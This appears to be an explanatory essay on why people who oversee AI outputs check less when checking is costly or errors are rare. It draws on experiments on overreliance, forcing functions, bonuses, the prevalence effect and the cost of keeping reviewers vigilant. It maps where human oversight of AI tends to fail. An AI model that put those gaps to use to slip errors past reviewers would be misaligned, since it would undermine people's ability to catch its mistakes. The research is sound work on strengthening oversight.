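Suppose 5% of the claims in the 40-claim report are wrong, a check finds 80% of errors, and each error that gets through takes the reviewer an hour to explain and rewrite. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes. If every check took four minutes, as in the earlier illustration, the reviewer would lose time by checking any of the claims.

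In practice some claims take seconds to check and others half an hour. A simple way to represent this is an exponential distribution, in which short checks are common and long ones are rare. With a mean of three minutes, for example, about 28% of checks take less than a minute and about 4% take more than ten. If m is the mean, the share of claims worth checking is

1 − e^(−pdL/m).

For the reviewer, who checks only those claims that take less than 2.4 minutes, the results are these.

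| Mean cost of a check | Claims checked | Errors caught | Time spent checking the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 91% | 73% | 28 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 55% | 44% | 23 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 21% | 17% | 10 minutes |

On these numbers, a reviewer whose checks take ten times as long spends about a third as much time checking in total, because most of the claims are no longer worth checking. The exact percentages depend on the exponential distribution, on the reviewer being able to guess how long each check will take, and on errors being as common among claims that are quick to check as among the rest. If errors cluster in claims that take a long time to check, the reviewer catches fewer than the table shows.

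The rule can also be used to set the length of a check. In the earlier foraging example, t minutes of reading were assumed to yield a share 1 − e^(−t/2) of the evidence in a source. If that share is also the chance of catching an error, this reviewer should read for only about 50 seconds, which is long enough to catch about a third of the errors. When the stakes are low, it can therefore be rational for a reviewer to skim, even knowing that a skim will miss most of the errors.

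### What the overseer loses and what the organisation loses

The L in the rule is the overseer's own loss, which can be much smaller than the total damage. An error in the report might mean an awkward hour for the reviewer, but ten hours of lost staff time, or the equivalent in money, for the organisation. If the organisation values the reviewer's minutes as the reviewer does, a check is worth 24 minutes to the organisation and 2.4 to the reviewer. With checks that take ten minutes on average, the organisation would want 91% of the claims checked, while the reviewer would check 21%.

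Both parties in this example apply the same rule to the same report and differ only in how much an error would harm them, so the reviewer is neither lazy nor mistaken about the odds. Catalini and colleagues describe firms that release unverified work because others bear part of the risk. These firms stand in the same relation to the public as the reviewer does to the other party.

An organisation can narrow the gap by making the reviewer bear more of the loss, as a court does when it fines a lawyer over invented citations. It can also make checks quicker. In the formula, only the ratio of p × d × L to the mean cost matters, so multiplying the reviewer's loss by ten raises the check rate exactly as much as cutting the average check from ten minutes to one. But the reviewer would spend about four hours and 40 minutes on each report with the higher penalty, compared with 28 minutes with the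 quicker checks. If five reports arrived daily, relying on the penalty alone would require about 23 hours of checking a day, which is more time than the reviewer has.

### Telling the two models apart

An overseer who follows the check-or-accept rule and one who satisfices would both check less when checking becomes harder, but their behaviour should differ in the details.

| Situation | Check-or-accept rule | Satisficing |
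|---|---|---|
| Checks take longer | The reviewer skips the claims that take longest | The reviewer keeps checking but settles for weaker evidence |
| Errors become more damaging | The reviewer checks more claims | Little changes unless the standard rises too |
| The first source supports the claim | The reviewer opens a second if it is worth the time | The reviewer stops |
| The last ten sources were hard to reach | The next claim gets the usual treatment | The reviewer settles for weaker evidence on the next claim |

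These predictions follow from the two theories, but nobody has tested them as a set on people who oversee AI. The two theories also suggest different remedies. A satisficer who stops at the first supporting source may not respond to higher stakes, but might respond to an instruction that changes the standard, such as "find the table the figure came from".

A record of which claims a reviewer approved cannot show whether the reviewer stopped because another check was not worth the time or because the first source seemed good enough. Lecture slides from Columbia University describe the same ambiguity for choices in general. If people always look through the options in the same order, satisficing predicts the same choices as utility maximisation. If the order can vary, satisficing is consistent with any set of choices, because every option could have been good enough and the person could have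 taken the first one they saw.

Researchers therefore need to know which options a person looked at, and in what order. They can then test two predictions that Dean (2017) derives in *Behavioral Economics Spring 2017*. A satisficer should choose the last option examined, unless they have examined them all, and should be more likely to stop when the best option so far is a good one. Someone who decides beforehand to look at a fixed number of options would show neither pattern. The reviewer would be doing this if they opened two sources for every claim, whatever the first one showed.

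In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin had participants work out the value of each option from a string of positive and negative numbers, and indicate at every moment of the search which option they preferred. Most participants searched one option at a time and stopped when they found one above a threshold value. That threshold changed systematically with the circumstances of the choice, but an optimal stopper's threshold would also change. The experiment is good evidence that people search one option at a time until one meets their threshold, and weaker evidence about how they set that threshold.

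To find out how overseers set their standards for evidence, an experimenter would have to randomly vary the effort that checking takes and the penalty for missed errors, and record every source people open and how long they spend on it. The experimenter should also vary the order of the work. Half of the reviewers could start with ten claims whose sources are hard to reach and the other half with ten whose sources are easy to reach, before everyone checks the same twenty additional claims. If the first group accepts weaker evidence on those twenty, its standards have slipped as Simon described.

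The two groups would need to spend the same time on their first ten claims, because time alone can lower standards. *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market* (Brown, Flinn and Schotter, 2011) had people search for wage offers in real time. Conditions never changed, so the best minimum wage to accept stayed constant, but the minimum people actually accepted fell sharply as they searched. The data better supported the explanation that time spent searching became more burdensome to them than the explanation that they were reacting to costs they had already run up. If so, a tired reviewer's falling standards would still fit the check-or-accept rule, with a c that grows during the day.

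### A simulated user with a limited budget

Both models can be combined with a limit on how much a person can check. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates people who read a mixture of human and AI-written answers online. Each simulated user has a budget of effort. Checking an answer uses some of this budget, and harder answers use more. Part of the budget returns at the end of each session. The user also estimates how reliable human and AI answers are in each subject, and updates these estimates with experience.

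The user accepts, verifies or discards each answer based on the expected value of each option. The choice depends on trust, the remaining budget and the stakes, which are high for medicine and low for casual questions. Checking correctly identifies whether an answer is true 80% of the time. If the user wants to verify an answer but has too little budget left, they accept it.

That last step is the main addition to the check-or-accept rule, in which an overseer skips a check because it is not worth the effort. A simulated user may skip a check that is well worth the effort because earlier checks have used up the effort available. If someone reads a 40-claim report from the beginning, errors near the end would therefore be more likely to be missed, however serious they are.

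Zerhoudi ran 200 simulated users through 50 sessions of ten answers each, half of them written by AI.

| Simulated user | Answers verified | Regret rate, all subjects | Regret rate, medicine and finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 15.0% | 17.1% |
| Limited budget | 34.5% | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| No budget limit | 70.2% | 7.8% | 5.1% |

"Regret" here effectively means accepting false answers. In medicine and finance, users with a limited budget did about half as much checking as users without a limit, but achieved only about 40% of the reduction in regret. On casual questions, the stakes were so low that users almost never checked an answer, so checking did not change the regret rate.

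These figures depend on settings that Zerhoudi chose largely from published surveys and experiments, so they cannot show that real people verify about a third of what they read. The simulation is more useful for showing how much a limit on effort could matter if people have one. Zerhoudi says the users had to be simulated because no public dataset records what real people click and verify when human-written and AI-written results appear together. Evidence on whether overseers respond to the effort a check takes has to come from narrower experiments, in which researchers make checking harder or easier and count how often people still do it.

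## Do people check less when checking costs more?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from an experiment that didn't involve AI. Gray, Sims and colleagues (2006), in *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis*, had students copy patterns of eight coloured blocks on a computer screen. The pattern, the supply of blocks and the copy were in separate windows. Grey boxes covered all three, and participants could uncover only one at a time. They could look at the pattern as often as they liked, either returning to it for every block or memorising several blocks in one look.

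### What a one-second delay does

In the first experiment, one group saw the pattern as soon as they moved the cursor into its window, and another group had to wait one second. The delay cut the average number of looks per pattern from 6.4 to 4.1. It also lengthened the first look from 1.2 to 2.3 seconds and raised the number of blocks people placed correctly after that look from 1.9 to 2.9.

A later experiment compared six delays, with a separate group of students for each.

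| Delay before the pattern appeared | Looks per pattern | Length of first look | Blocks placed correctly after first look |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 1.6 seconds | 2.0 |
| 0.2 seconds | 4.8 | 1.7 seconds | 2.4 |
| 0.4 seconds | 4.5 | 1.9 seconds | 2.5 |
| 0.8 seconds | 3.7 | 2.4 seconds | 2.9 |
| 1.6 seconds | 3.5 | 3.6 seconds | 3.1 |
| 3.2 seconds | 2.9 | 4.6 seconds | 3.6 |

The marginal value theorem predicts this pattern of fewer, longer looks when patches are further apart. The first 0.8 seconds of delay accounted for about 70% of the total drop in looks. If the same holds for overseers, which nobody has shown, eliminating a short wait might increase checking more than cutting a long wait to a moderate one.

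Gray and colleagues' results fit better with the idea that people minimise time, whether they spend it looking or remembering, than with some psychologists' earlier proposal that people avoid using memory wherever they can, even if looking again takes longer. When the researchers made the pattern harder to uncover by shrinking the button participants had to click, the number of looks also fell, from 5.1 to 3.5. A computer model that learned to finish each pattern as quickly as possible, with realistic limits on its memory, behaved much like the students.

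Relying on memory led to more mistakes. An earlier report on the task, *Memory versus Perceptual-Motor Tradeoffs in a Blocks World Task* (Fu and Gray, 2000), found 0.68 errors per pattern with the one-second delay and 0.33 without it. Students corrected most of these errors before declaring the pattern finished, and the number left uncorrected did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

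Fu and Gray also counted how often students went back and forth between the pattern and their copy without carrying a block, which is the closest thing in the task to checking finished work. Students did this 0.31 times per pattern without the delay and 0.17 times with it, but the difference was not significant. A third group, who uncovered the pattern by holding down a key, made significantly more comparisons than the other two, at 0.57 per pattern. That is hard to explain by time alone, because Gray and colleagues estimate that pressing the key was only about 0.05 seconds faster than moving the cursor. The evidence that delays reduce looking is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduce checking of completed work.

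### Trusting a faulty memory

People will even skip checking something when doing so would have saved them time. In *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, Gray and Fu (2004) had 72 students program a simulated video recorder to record television shows. One group could see each show's channel, day and times throughout. Another had to click on a grey box to see each detail. A third memorised the details and passed a test on them before starting. Everyone had to program each of four shows correctly twice in a row, so mistakes kept them in the experiment longer.

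The students who had memorised the details made the fewest errors. The other two groups could have avoided errors by checking their settings against the listed details before they finished, but they often relied on weak memories instead. Gray and Fu estimate that uncovering a detail took 1 to 1.5 seconds, while recalling a weak memory took 0.5 to 1 second. Recall was usually quicker at each step, but it made the whole task longer.

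The group that had to click did worst, but not significantly worse than the group that only had to glance down. The experiment shows that people rely on unreliable memories even when they can easily look up the right answer, but it doesn't establish how much having to click contributed. A reviewer who has already seen the table of hospital admissions might similarly approve a later sentence because its figure "sounds right" instead of reopening the evaluation.

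Students in these experiments had to look at the information at some point because they needed it for their own task, but an overseer judges finished work and can approve it without looking at anything.

### Accepting the wrong exit from a maze

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 731 people to test whether overreliance depends on effort. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people working alone achieved in pilot tests.

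The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also got an explanation, either as a path highlighted on the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the error.

The table shows the differences in overreliance estimated with the researchers' statistical models. A positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first. Under the models, the true difference has a 95% probability of lying within the interval.

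| Comparison | Mazes | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes against easy mazes, no explanation | Easy and medium | 4.0 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| No explanation against highlighted path | Easy | 0.2 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| No explanation against highlighted path | Medium | 0.9 | −0.3 to 2.1 |
| No explanation against highlighted path | Hard | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| Written directions against highlighted path | Medium | 1.6 | 0.6 to 2.8 |
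| Written directions against highlighted path | Hard | 1.6 | 0.7 to 2.6 |
| Bonus of 1 cent against bonus of 50 cents | Hard | 0.9 | 0.4 to 1.5 |

These estimates are probably log-odds, the usual scale for a yes-or-no outcome. If so, a difference of 1.7 is large. For example, someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong exit when given no explanation would have about a 15% chance when shown the highlighted path.

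In the first study, highlighted paths reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes. Following the path saves little effort in an easy maze, which people can solve almost at a glance. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a benefit in medium mazes too, but didn't find a clear one. Written directions were no better than no explanation, probably because people had to translate each word into a move on the grid. An explanation has to make checking substantially easier before it changes what people accept.

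The third study took this idea to an extreme. For 15 participants, the part of the path after the AI crossed a wall turned blue, which made the error obvious. None of them accepted a wrong exit, but each saw only about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate of accepting wrong exits could still be several per cent. The result also has limited practical use, because a real AI system that could mark exactly where it went wrong could usually have avoided the error.

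In the fourth study, participants earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was higher. The last study estimated how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. Participants chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits with an explanation as well. They would give up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one. A hundred credits were worth at most 10 cents, so each of these differences was less than 2 cents.

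The studies measured how often people accepted wrong exits, not how often they checked. Someone might accept a wrong exit in a hard maze without tracing the path, or might trace it and miss the wall. Harder mazes make both more likely. The pay study is the best evidence that people choose how much effort to put in, because a bonus cannot make a maze easier. Even in that study, people may have checked as often as before but more carefully.

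### Whether overreliance is a habit or a choice

On a rival account, people rarely consider whether each individual check is worth the effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, start from dual-process theory, which says that people make most everyday decisions by fast, automatic thinking and seldom think analytically because it is slower and takes effort. On this view, people form a general impression of how competent an AI system is and then follow it out of habit. An explanation can strengthen that impression even if nobody reads it. Anchoring may add to the problem, because people tend to stay close to a suggestion once they have seen it.

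If overreliance is a habit, interrupting the habit should reduce it. Buçinca and colleagues tested three interruptions, which they call cognitive forcing functions. One made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

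| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with ordinary explanations | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on the same meals. Across all meals, forcing functions made no significant difference. People also tended to dislike the designs that worked best against wrong suggestions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

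When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the right replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. The gain for everyone else was smaller and not statistically significant. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient to replace.

Vasconcelos and colleagues respond that overreliance is a strategic choice. People rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, and they correct a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so they can resist AI suggestions when it matters or when the error is obvious. The researchers argue that explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task alone. In their view, forcing functions work by changing the effort involved, for example by making it less convenient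 to rely on the AI.

This explanation fits some forcing functions better than others. Someone who has had to decide first can compare their answer with the AI's with almost no further effort. But accepting the AI's suggestion is just as easy after a 30-second wait as it would have been without one. The wait could still help people who use it to form their own answer, as Buçinca and colleagues suggest. If someone who had already chosen the right ingredient then switched to the AI's wrong one, anchoring could explain the switch, but saving effort could not.

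Participants may also have followed the AI because it was a better judge than they were. Participants without AI found the right ingredient in 42% of meals, while someone who accepted every AI suggestion would have been right in 75%. Following the AI was therefore a good policy overall, even though it looks like overreliance whenever the AI was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this problem by making the AI about as accurate as people. They also removed as many cues to trust as they could, such as information about the AI's accuracy. Their experiments therefore show that effort and pay matter when trust is kept low, but not how much trust would matter in ordinary use.

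The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the dispute implies. In the check-or-accept rule, the value of a check depends on how likely the overseer thinks an error is. An explanation that sounds competent can lower that estimate, so even someone who sensibly weighs effort against benefit may check less. The accounts do differ on what would help. An organisation can interrupt people who accept errors out of habit, but if they accept errors because checking takes too much effort, it has to make checks easier or more rewarding. *VArify* (2026), a paper on checking AI answers about food science, notes that forcing functions encourage people to reflect but don't help them find where an answer went wrong.

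### Paying people to decide for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and IBM, set out the cost-benefit argument formally. A person can accept an AI system's answer or solve the problem alone. Let P_AI and P_H be the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ the effort of solving the problem, γ the reward for a correct answer and β the penalty for a wrong one. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when

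P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a person would be right 80% of the time, solving the problem takes effort worth 2 pence, and a right answer leaves them 10 pence better off than a wrong one. The effort is worth 20% of the gain from a right answer, so the threshold is 80% − 20% = 60%. They will therefore accept answers from an AI that is right 70% of the time, even though they would be right more often alone. This is reasonable for them but bad for anyone who needs the most accurate answer.

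As a remedy, the researchers propose a bonus θ for solving the problem correctly without accepting the AI's answer. If θ = λ/P_H, the bonus exactly offsets the effort on average, and the person accepts the AI's answer only when the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are.

In one experiment on bonuses, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they had solved the problem themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 pence if they had solved the problem themselves and the AI had low confidence on that image.

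| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images classified | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Pay had a large effect on whether people accepted the AI's answer directly, but part of that change was nominal. With a bonus on every image, people often chose to solve the problem themselves and then gave the answer the AI had already suggested. Some of them must have agreed with it, but others admitted they were collecting the bonus. The acceptance rate also includes correct AI answers, so not all of its drop from 50.5% to 13.0% was a drop in overreliance. People paid to work alone also rejected more help on images where the AI was better than they were.

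The targeted bonus seemed to help most on images where people outperformed the AI, raising accuracy there from 49.9% to 57.3%. Holstein and colleagues report that this gain and the small differences in overall accuracy are highly significant, but their tests give more weight to some participants than to others. The gain is only a quarter of a standard deviation and the overall differences are about a tenth, so an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people would not reliably detect either. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that pay changes how people use AI advice, but weak evidence that it makes their answers more accurate.

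The copied answers suggest that an organisation that pays reviewers for each claim they mark "checked" may get more marks without getting more checks. Holstein and colleagues could detect copying by comparing answers with the AI's, but a reviewer's approval of a claim looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the source.

### Checking answers from language models

Recent experiments with language models give both accounts some support. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared how well people judged AI-written answers when given the source document alone, passages retrieved from it, or an explanation written by a language model. Compared with the document alone, the passages made people rely on the AI less, while the explanation made them rely on it more and miss errors. Passages and explanations both save the reader some searching, so a simple effort-based account would not predict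 opposite effects. People seem more inclined to accept a verdict when the explanation also recommends it. On more complex answers, such as lists and summaries, people were somewhat less accurate with either passages or an explanation than with the document alone.

People also check more when they have a useful hint that something is wrong. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty. When the display marked uncertainty about the relations stated in an answer, people clicked on source links in 20.4% of cases where the AI was wrong and 11.8% where it was right. When it gave one overall rating for the answer, people reported searching the internet in 51.2% of wrong cases and 39.7% of right ones. Checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers when there was no display or when it marked individual tokens (words or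 fragments of words). These results fit the check-or-accept rule, since a hint raises the expected value of a check. But even when uncertain relations were marked, people left the links unopened in about four-fifths of the cases where the AI was wrong.

In surveys, people report checking more often than the click counts suggest. About 75% of respondents who answered the question in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* said they check AI output at least some of the time. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them, and another 51% said they do so selectively. One participant was more likely to check when a wrong answer would do more harm, when they knew less about the subject and when the answer seemed illogical, which is close to the check-or-accept rule. Others checked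 only if an answer seemed strange or unclear, so they would miss plausible errors. The surveys and click counts cover different people and tasks, so they cannot be compared directly, but a self-reported habit of checking is poor evidence of whether someone checked a particular answer.

None of these experiments repeated Gray and colleagues' blocks test with a language model, changing only the time needed to reach the evidence and counting how often people looked. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people answering medical questions fact-checked significantly less, and did worse, when they had access to AI. This shows that having a ready answer can reduce checking, but leaves open whether easier access to sources would have restored it.

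### From mazes to professional review

The blocks experiments concern decisions that take a few seconds at most. Gray and colleagues say that training or a deliberate strategy can override the tendency to save time at that scale. A reviewer deciding whether to spend ten minutes checking a 60-page evaluation has time to think about the choice, and may have a professional rule to follow. The direction of the effect probably carries over, since a ten-minute check takes far more of a working day than a one-second delay. But a manager can't use the effect sizes in the tables to predict how many extra checks would result from halving access time.

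Mazes are also easier to judge than most professional work. Anyone who sees a path cross a wall knows it is wrong, but the reviewer who finds the admissions table still has to decide whether the programme caused the fall. The explanations in the maze studies always recorded the AI's path accurately, and Vasconcelos and colleagues note that real AI systems do not provide such ideal explanations. A highlighted passage that leaves out the age restriction on the 12% figure would make the claim quicker to check but the error harder to find.

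Professionals might check more or less than students and paid online participants do. A doctor or lawyer has more to lose from an error than a 50-cent bonus, which should encourage checking, but large caseloads could discourage it. Holstein and colleagues expect overreliance to be a particular concern in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where independent judgement takes a lot of effort and pay may not reflect its value. They did not test this on professionals.

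Expertise does not seem to be enough to protect reviewers from misplaced trust. *VArify* cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which even specialists in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) could place too much trust in wrong language-model outputs that came with helpful-looking diagrams. That experiment was about how evidence looks, not how long it takes to check. Testing the effect of checking time directly would need working reviewers and real reports with known errors.

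Such a test would also need a realistic error rate. The AI systems in the maze and meal experiments were wrong in a fifth to a quarter of cases, so participants who checked carefully would have found errors regularly. A reviewer whose AI system gets one claim in a hundred wrong could check all 40 claims in a report and find no errors.

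## What happens to checking when the AI is usually right?

Under the check-or-accept rule, overseers should check less as the AI improves, because a check is worth less when errors are rarer. The rule gives the following results for the reviewer in the earlier example, with checks averaging three minutes.

| AI error rate | Claims checked | Time spent on a 40-claim report | Errors per 1,000 claims | Errors accepted per 1,000 claims |
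|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 23 minutes | 50 | 28 |
| 1% | 15% | 1.4 minutes | 10 | 8.8 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1 second | 1 | 0.99 |

When the AI's error rate falls by four-fifths, from 5% to 1%, the number of errors the reviewer accepts falls by only about two-thirds. With a more skilled reviewer, a better AI can even increase the number of accepted errors. If checks find 95% of errors instead of 80%, cutting the AI's error rate from 15% to 8% raises accepted errors from about 16 to about 21 per thousand claims, because the reviewer checks 78% of claims instead of 94%.

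These figures treat d as fixed, so they only cover errors that get through because nobody looked, plus a constant share that checkers miss. Research on visual search suggests that d falls too, because people who look are more likely to miss something when it is rare.

### Missing what rarely appears

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that when they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed quadrupled. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing prevalence alone has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more across a wide range of tasks.

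Experts at work also seem more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports an experiment in a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload, so that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

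The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would have worked against the result. They could not have run a cleaner test, because the radiologists would have become suspicious at once if half the mammograms in the clinic had shown cancer.

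Detection depends on how often each kind of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the same holds for reports, a reviewer whose AI system often gets dates wrong but almost never invents a source might become good at noticing wrong dates but stay bad at noticing invented sources.

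### Why people miss rare targets

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible mechanisms for the effect. People may stop searching sooner, they may demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, or their attention may be drawn less to the target's features, such as the crossbar of a letter T.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong evidence that people were much more inclined to answer "absent" when targets were rare, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. People's ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The average shift is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme effects, a common sign that weak results have gone unpublished.

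Mind wandering may partly explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had people look for a coloured T among Ls in 1,420 displays, with a T in either 10% or 50% of them. For a quarter of the displays, they asked afterwards whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers accounted for this, prevalence added little to most of their predictions. They still conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect, partly because their best models were only slightly better than the alternatives. The researchers measured mind wandering but didn't control it, so people whose minds wandered more may have differed in other ways.

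Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem for overseers, who seldom learn whether their judgments were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people got this feedback after every display. When targets are rare, the feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, which strengthens the habit of answering "absent". In some categorization tasks, withholding feedback reverses the effect, and people count more borderline items as members of the rare category. An overseer looking for misleading claims might then flag more harmless ones as misleading claims become rarer. But the radiologists in the clinic still missed more of the inserted cancers, even though they got no feedback on the ones they missed.

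Reading a report also differs from scanning an image. A reviewer who has found the right table can see whether it gives the 12% figure, however rare errors are. The prevalence effect seems more likely to carry over to open-ended searches, such as skimming a log for anything odd. If the effect lowered this reviewer's d from 80% to 60% when the error rate fell to 1%, the check rate under the rule would be 11%, and the reviewer would catch about 7% of all errors, compared with 12% if d stayed at 80%.

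### Why vigilance gets more expensive

An organisation could try to pay reviewers to check more. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this becomes harder as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, people who review outputs that are almost always right will rarely find an error, so the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply.

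Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out a general version of the model. An employer cannot see how carefully someone reviews the AI's work, so it pays for accurate results. The AI is wrong with probability p. A person who makes effort e corrects an error with probability q(e), so the submitted work is right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e)).

If the AI is wrong with probability p, someone who approves everything unread is right with probability 1 − p. Careful checking can add at most p to that, which is very little if the AI is good. If the employer pays a bonus R for each correct result, and effort e catches an error with probability q(e), the effort earns the person only an extra R × p × q(e) on average. A rational person makes the effort only if the extra pay makes up for it, so R must grow in proportion to 1/p to sustain the same effort.

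Suppose, as an invented example, that checking a claim takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer and finds 80% of errors, and that each undetected error costs the organisation $1,000.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed for each correct claim | Value of a check to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 | $40 |
| 1% | $125 | $8 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $0.80 |

At an error rate of 5%, the organisation can afford the bonus. At 0.1%, a check is worth less than the $1 of effort it takes. In the middle row, a check takes $1 of effort and is worth $8, but motivating it with a bonus costs about $125 a claim, nearly all of it for claims the AI got right without help. The organisation will therefore go without a check that is worth making.

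According to Knowledge at Wharton, an organisation in this position might limit its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people more engaged. In Dell'Acqua's model of the same tension, from *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a better algorithm can reduce human effort so much that the person and the algorithm do worse together.

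Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate bonuses don't remove the problem. Under any scheme that depends only on accuracy and pays more for more correct answers, the payment needed grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. But for schemes in general, their lower bound on the payment grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, if people value each extra dollar equally. When the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, 1/p grows fifty-fold, but its logarithm grows only about 2.3-fold. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a clever scheme that is far cheaper than a simple bonus.

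The model also assumes that pay can never be negative. If the employer could fine the reviewer $125 for each missed error, the incentive at a 1% error rate would be the same as with the $125 bonus. A reviewer who checked everything would pay an average of only 25 cents a claim in fines, so an extra $1.25 a claim in basic pay would cover both the fines and the effort. The paradox therefore depends on employers being unable to impose large penalties. Most employers can't, because few people would accept a job in which one missed error could cost them a month's salary, and they can't punish errors that nobody discovers. Lawyers and doctors face heavy penalties for mistakes, so the argument applies less directly to them, although the threat of sanctions didn't stop the lawyers who filed invented citations.

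Some evidence supports the prediction that effort falls. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But the same people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, so a person can look less carefully and still overrule the AI when they shouldn't. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a similar result among hundreds of professional radiologists. The AI tool alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet those with access to it did about as well on average as those without.

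### What might keep people looking

Bastani and Cachon recommend rewarding oversight explicitly and giving people jobs that involve judging when to trust the AI instead of monitoring it constantly. They also favour AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. The check-or-accept rule shows how much predictability could help. Suppose that 1% of claims are wrong, but all the errors fall within one tenth of the claims, which the reviewer can recognise as risky. One in ten of those risky claims is wrong, so the reviewer in the first table would check 80% of them and none of the rest. This means checking 8% of all claims and catching 64% of the errors. If the same number of errors were spread evenly, the reviewer would check 15% of the claims and catch 12% of the errors.

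Wharton reports that Cachon also says anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. Under the rule, the check rate depends on the error rate divided by the average time a check takes, so when errors become five times rarer, checks must become five times faster to keep the check rate steady. For this reviewer, the average check would have to take 36 seconds instead of three minutes.

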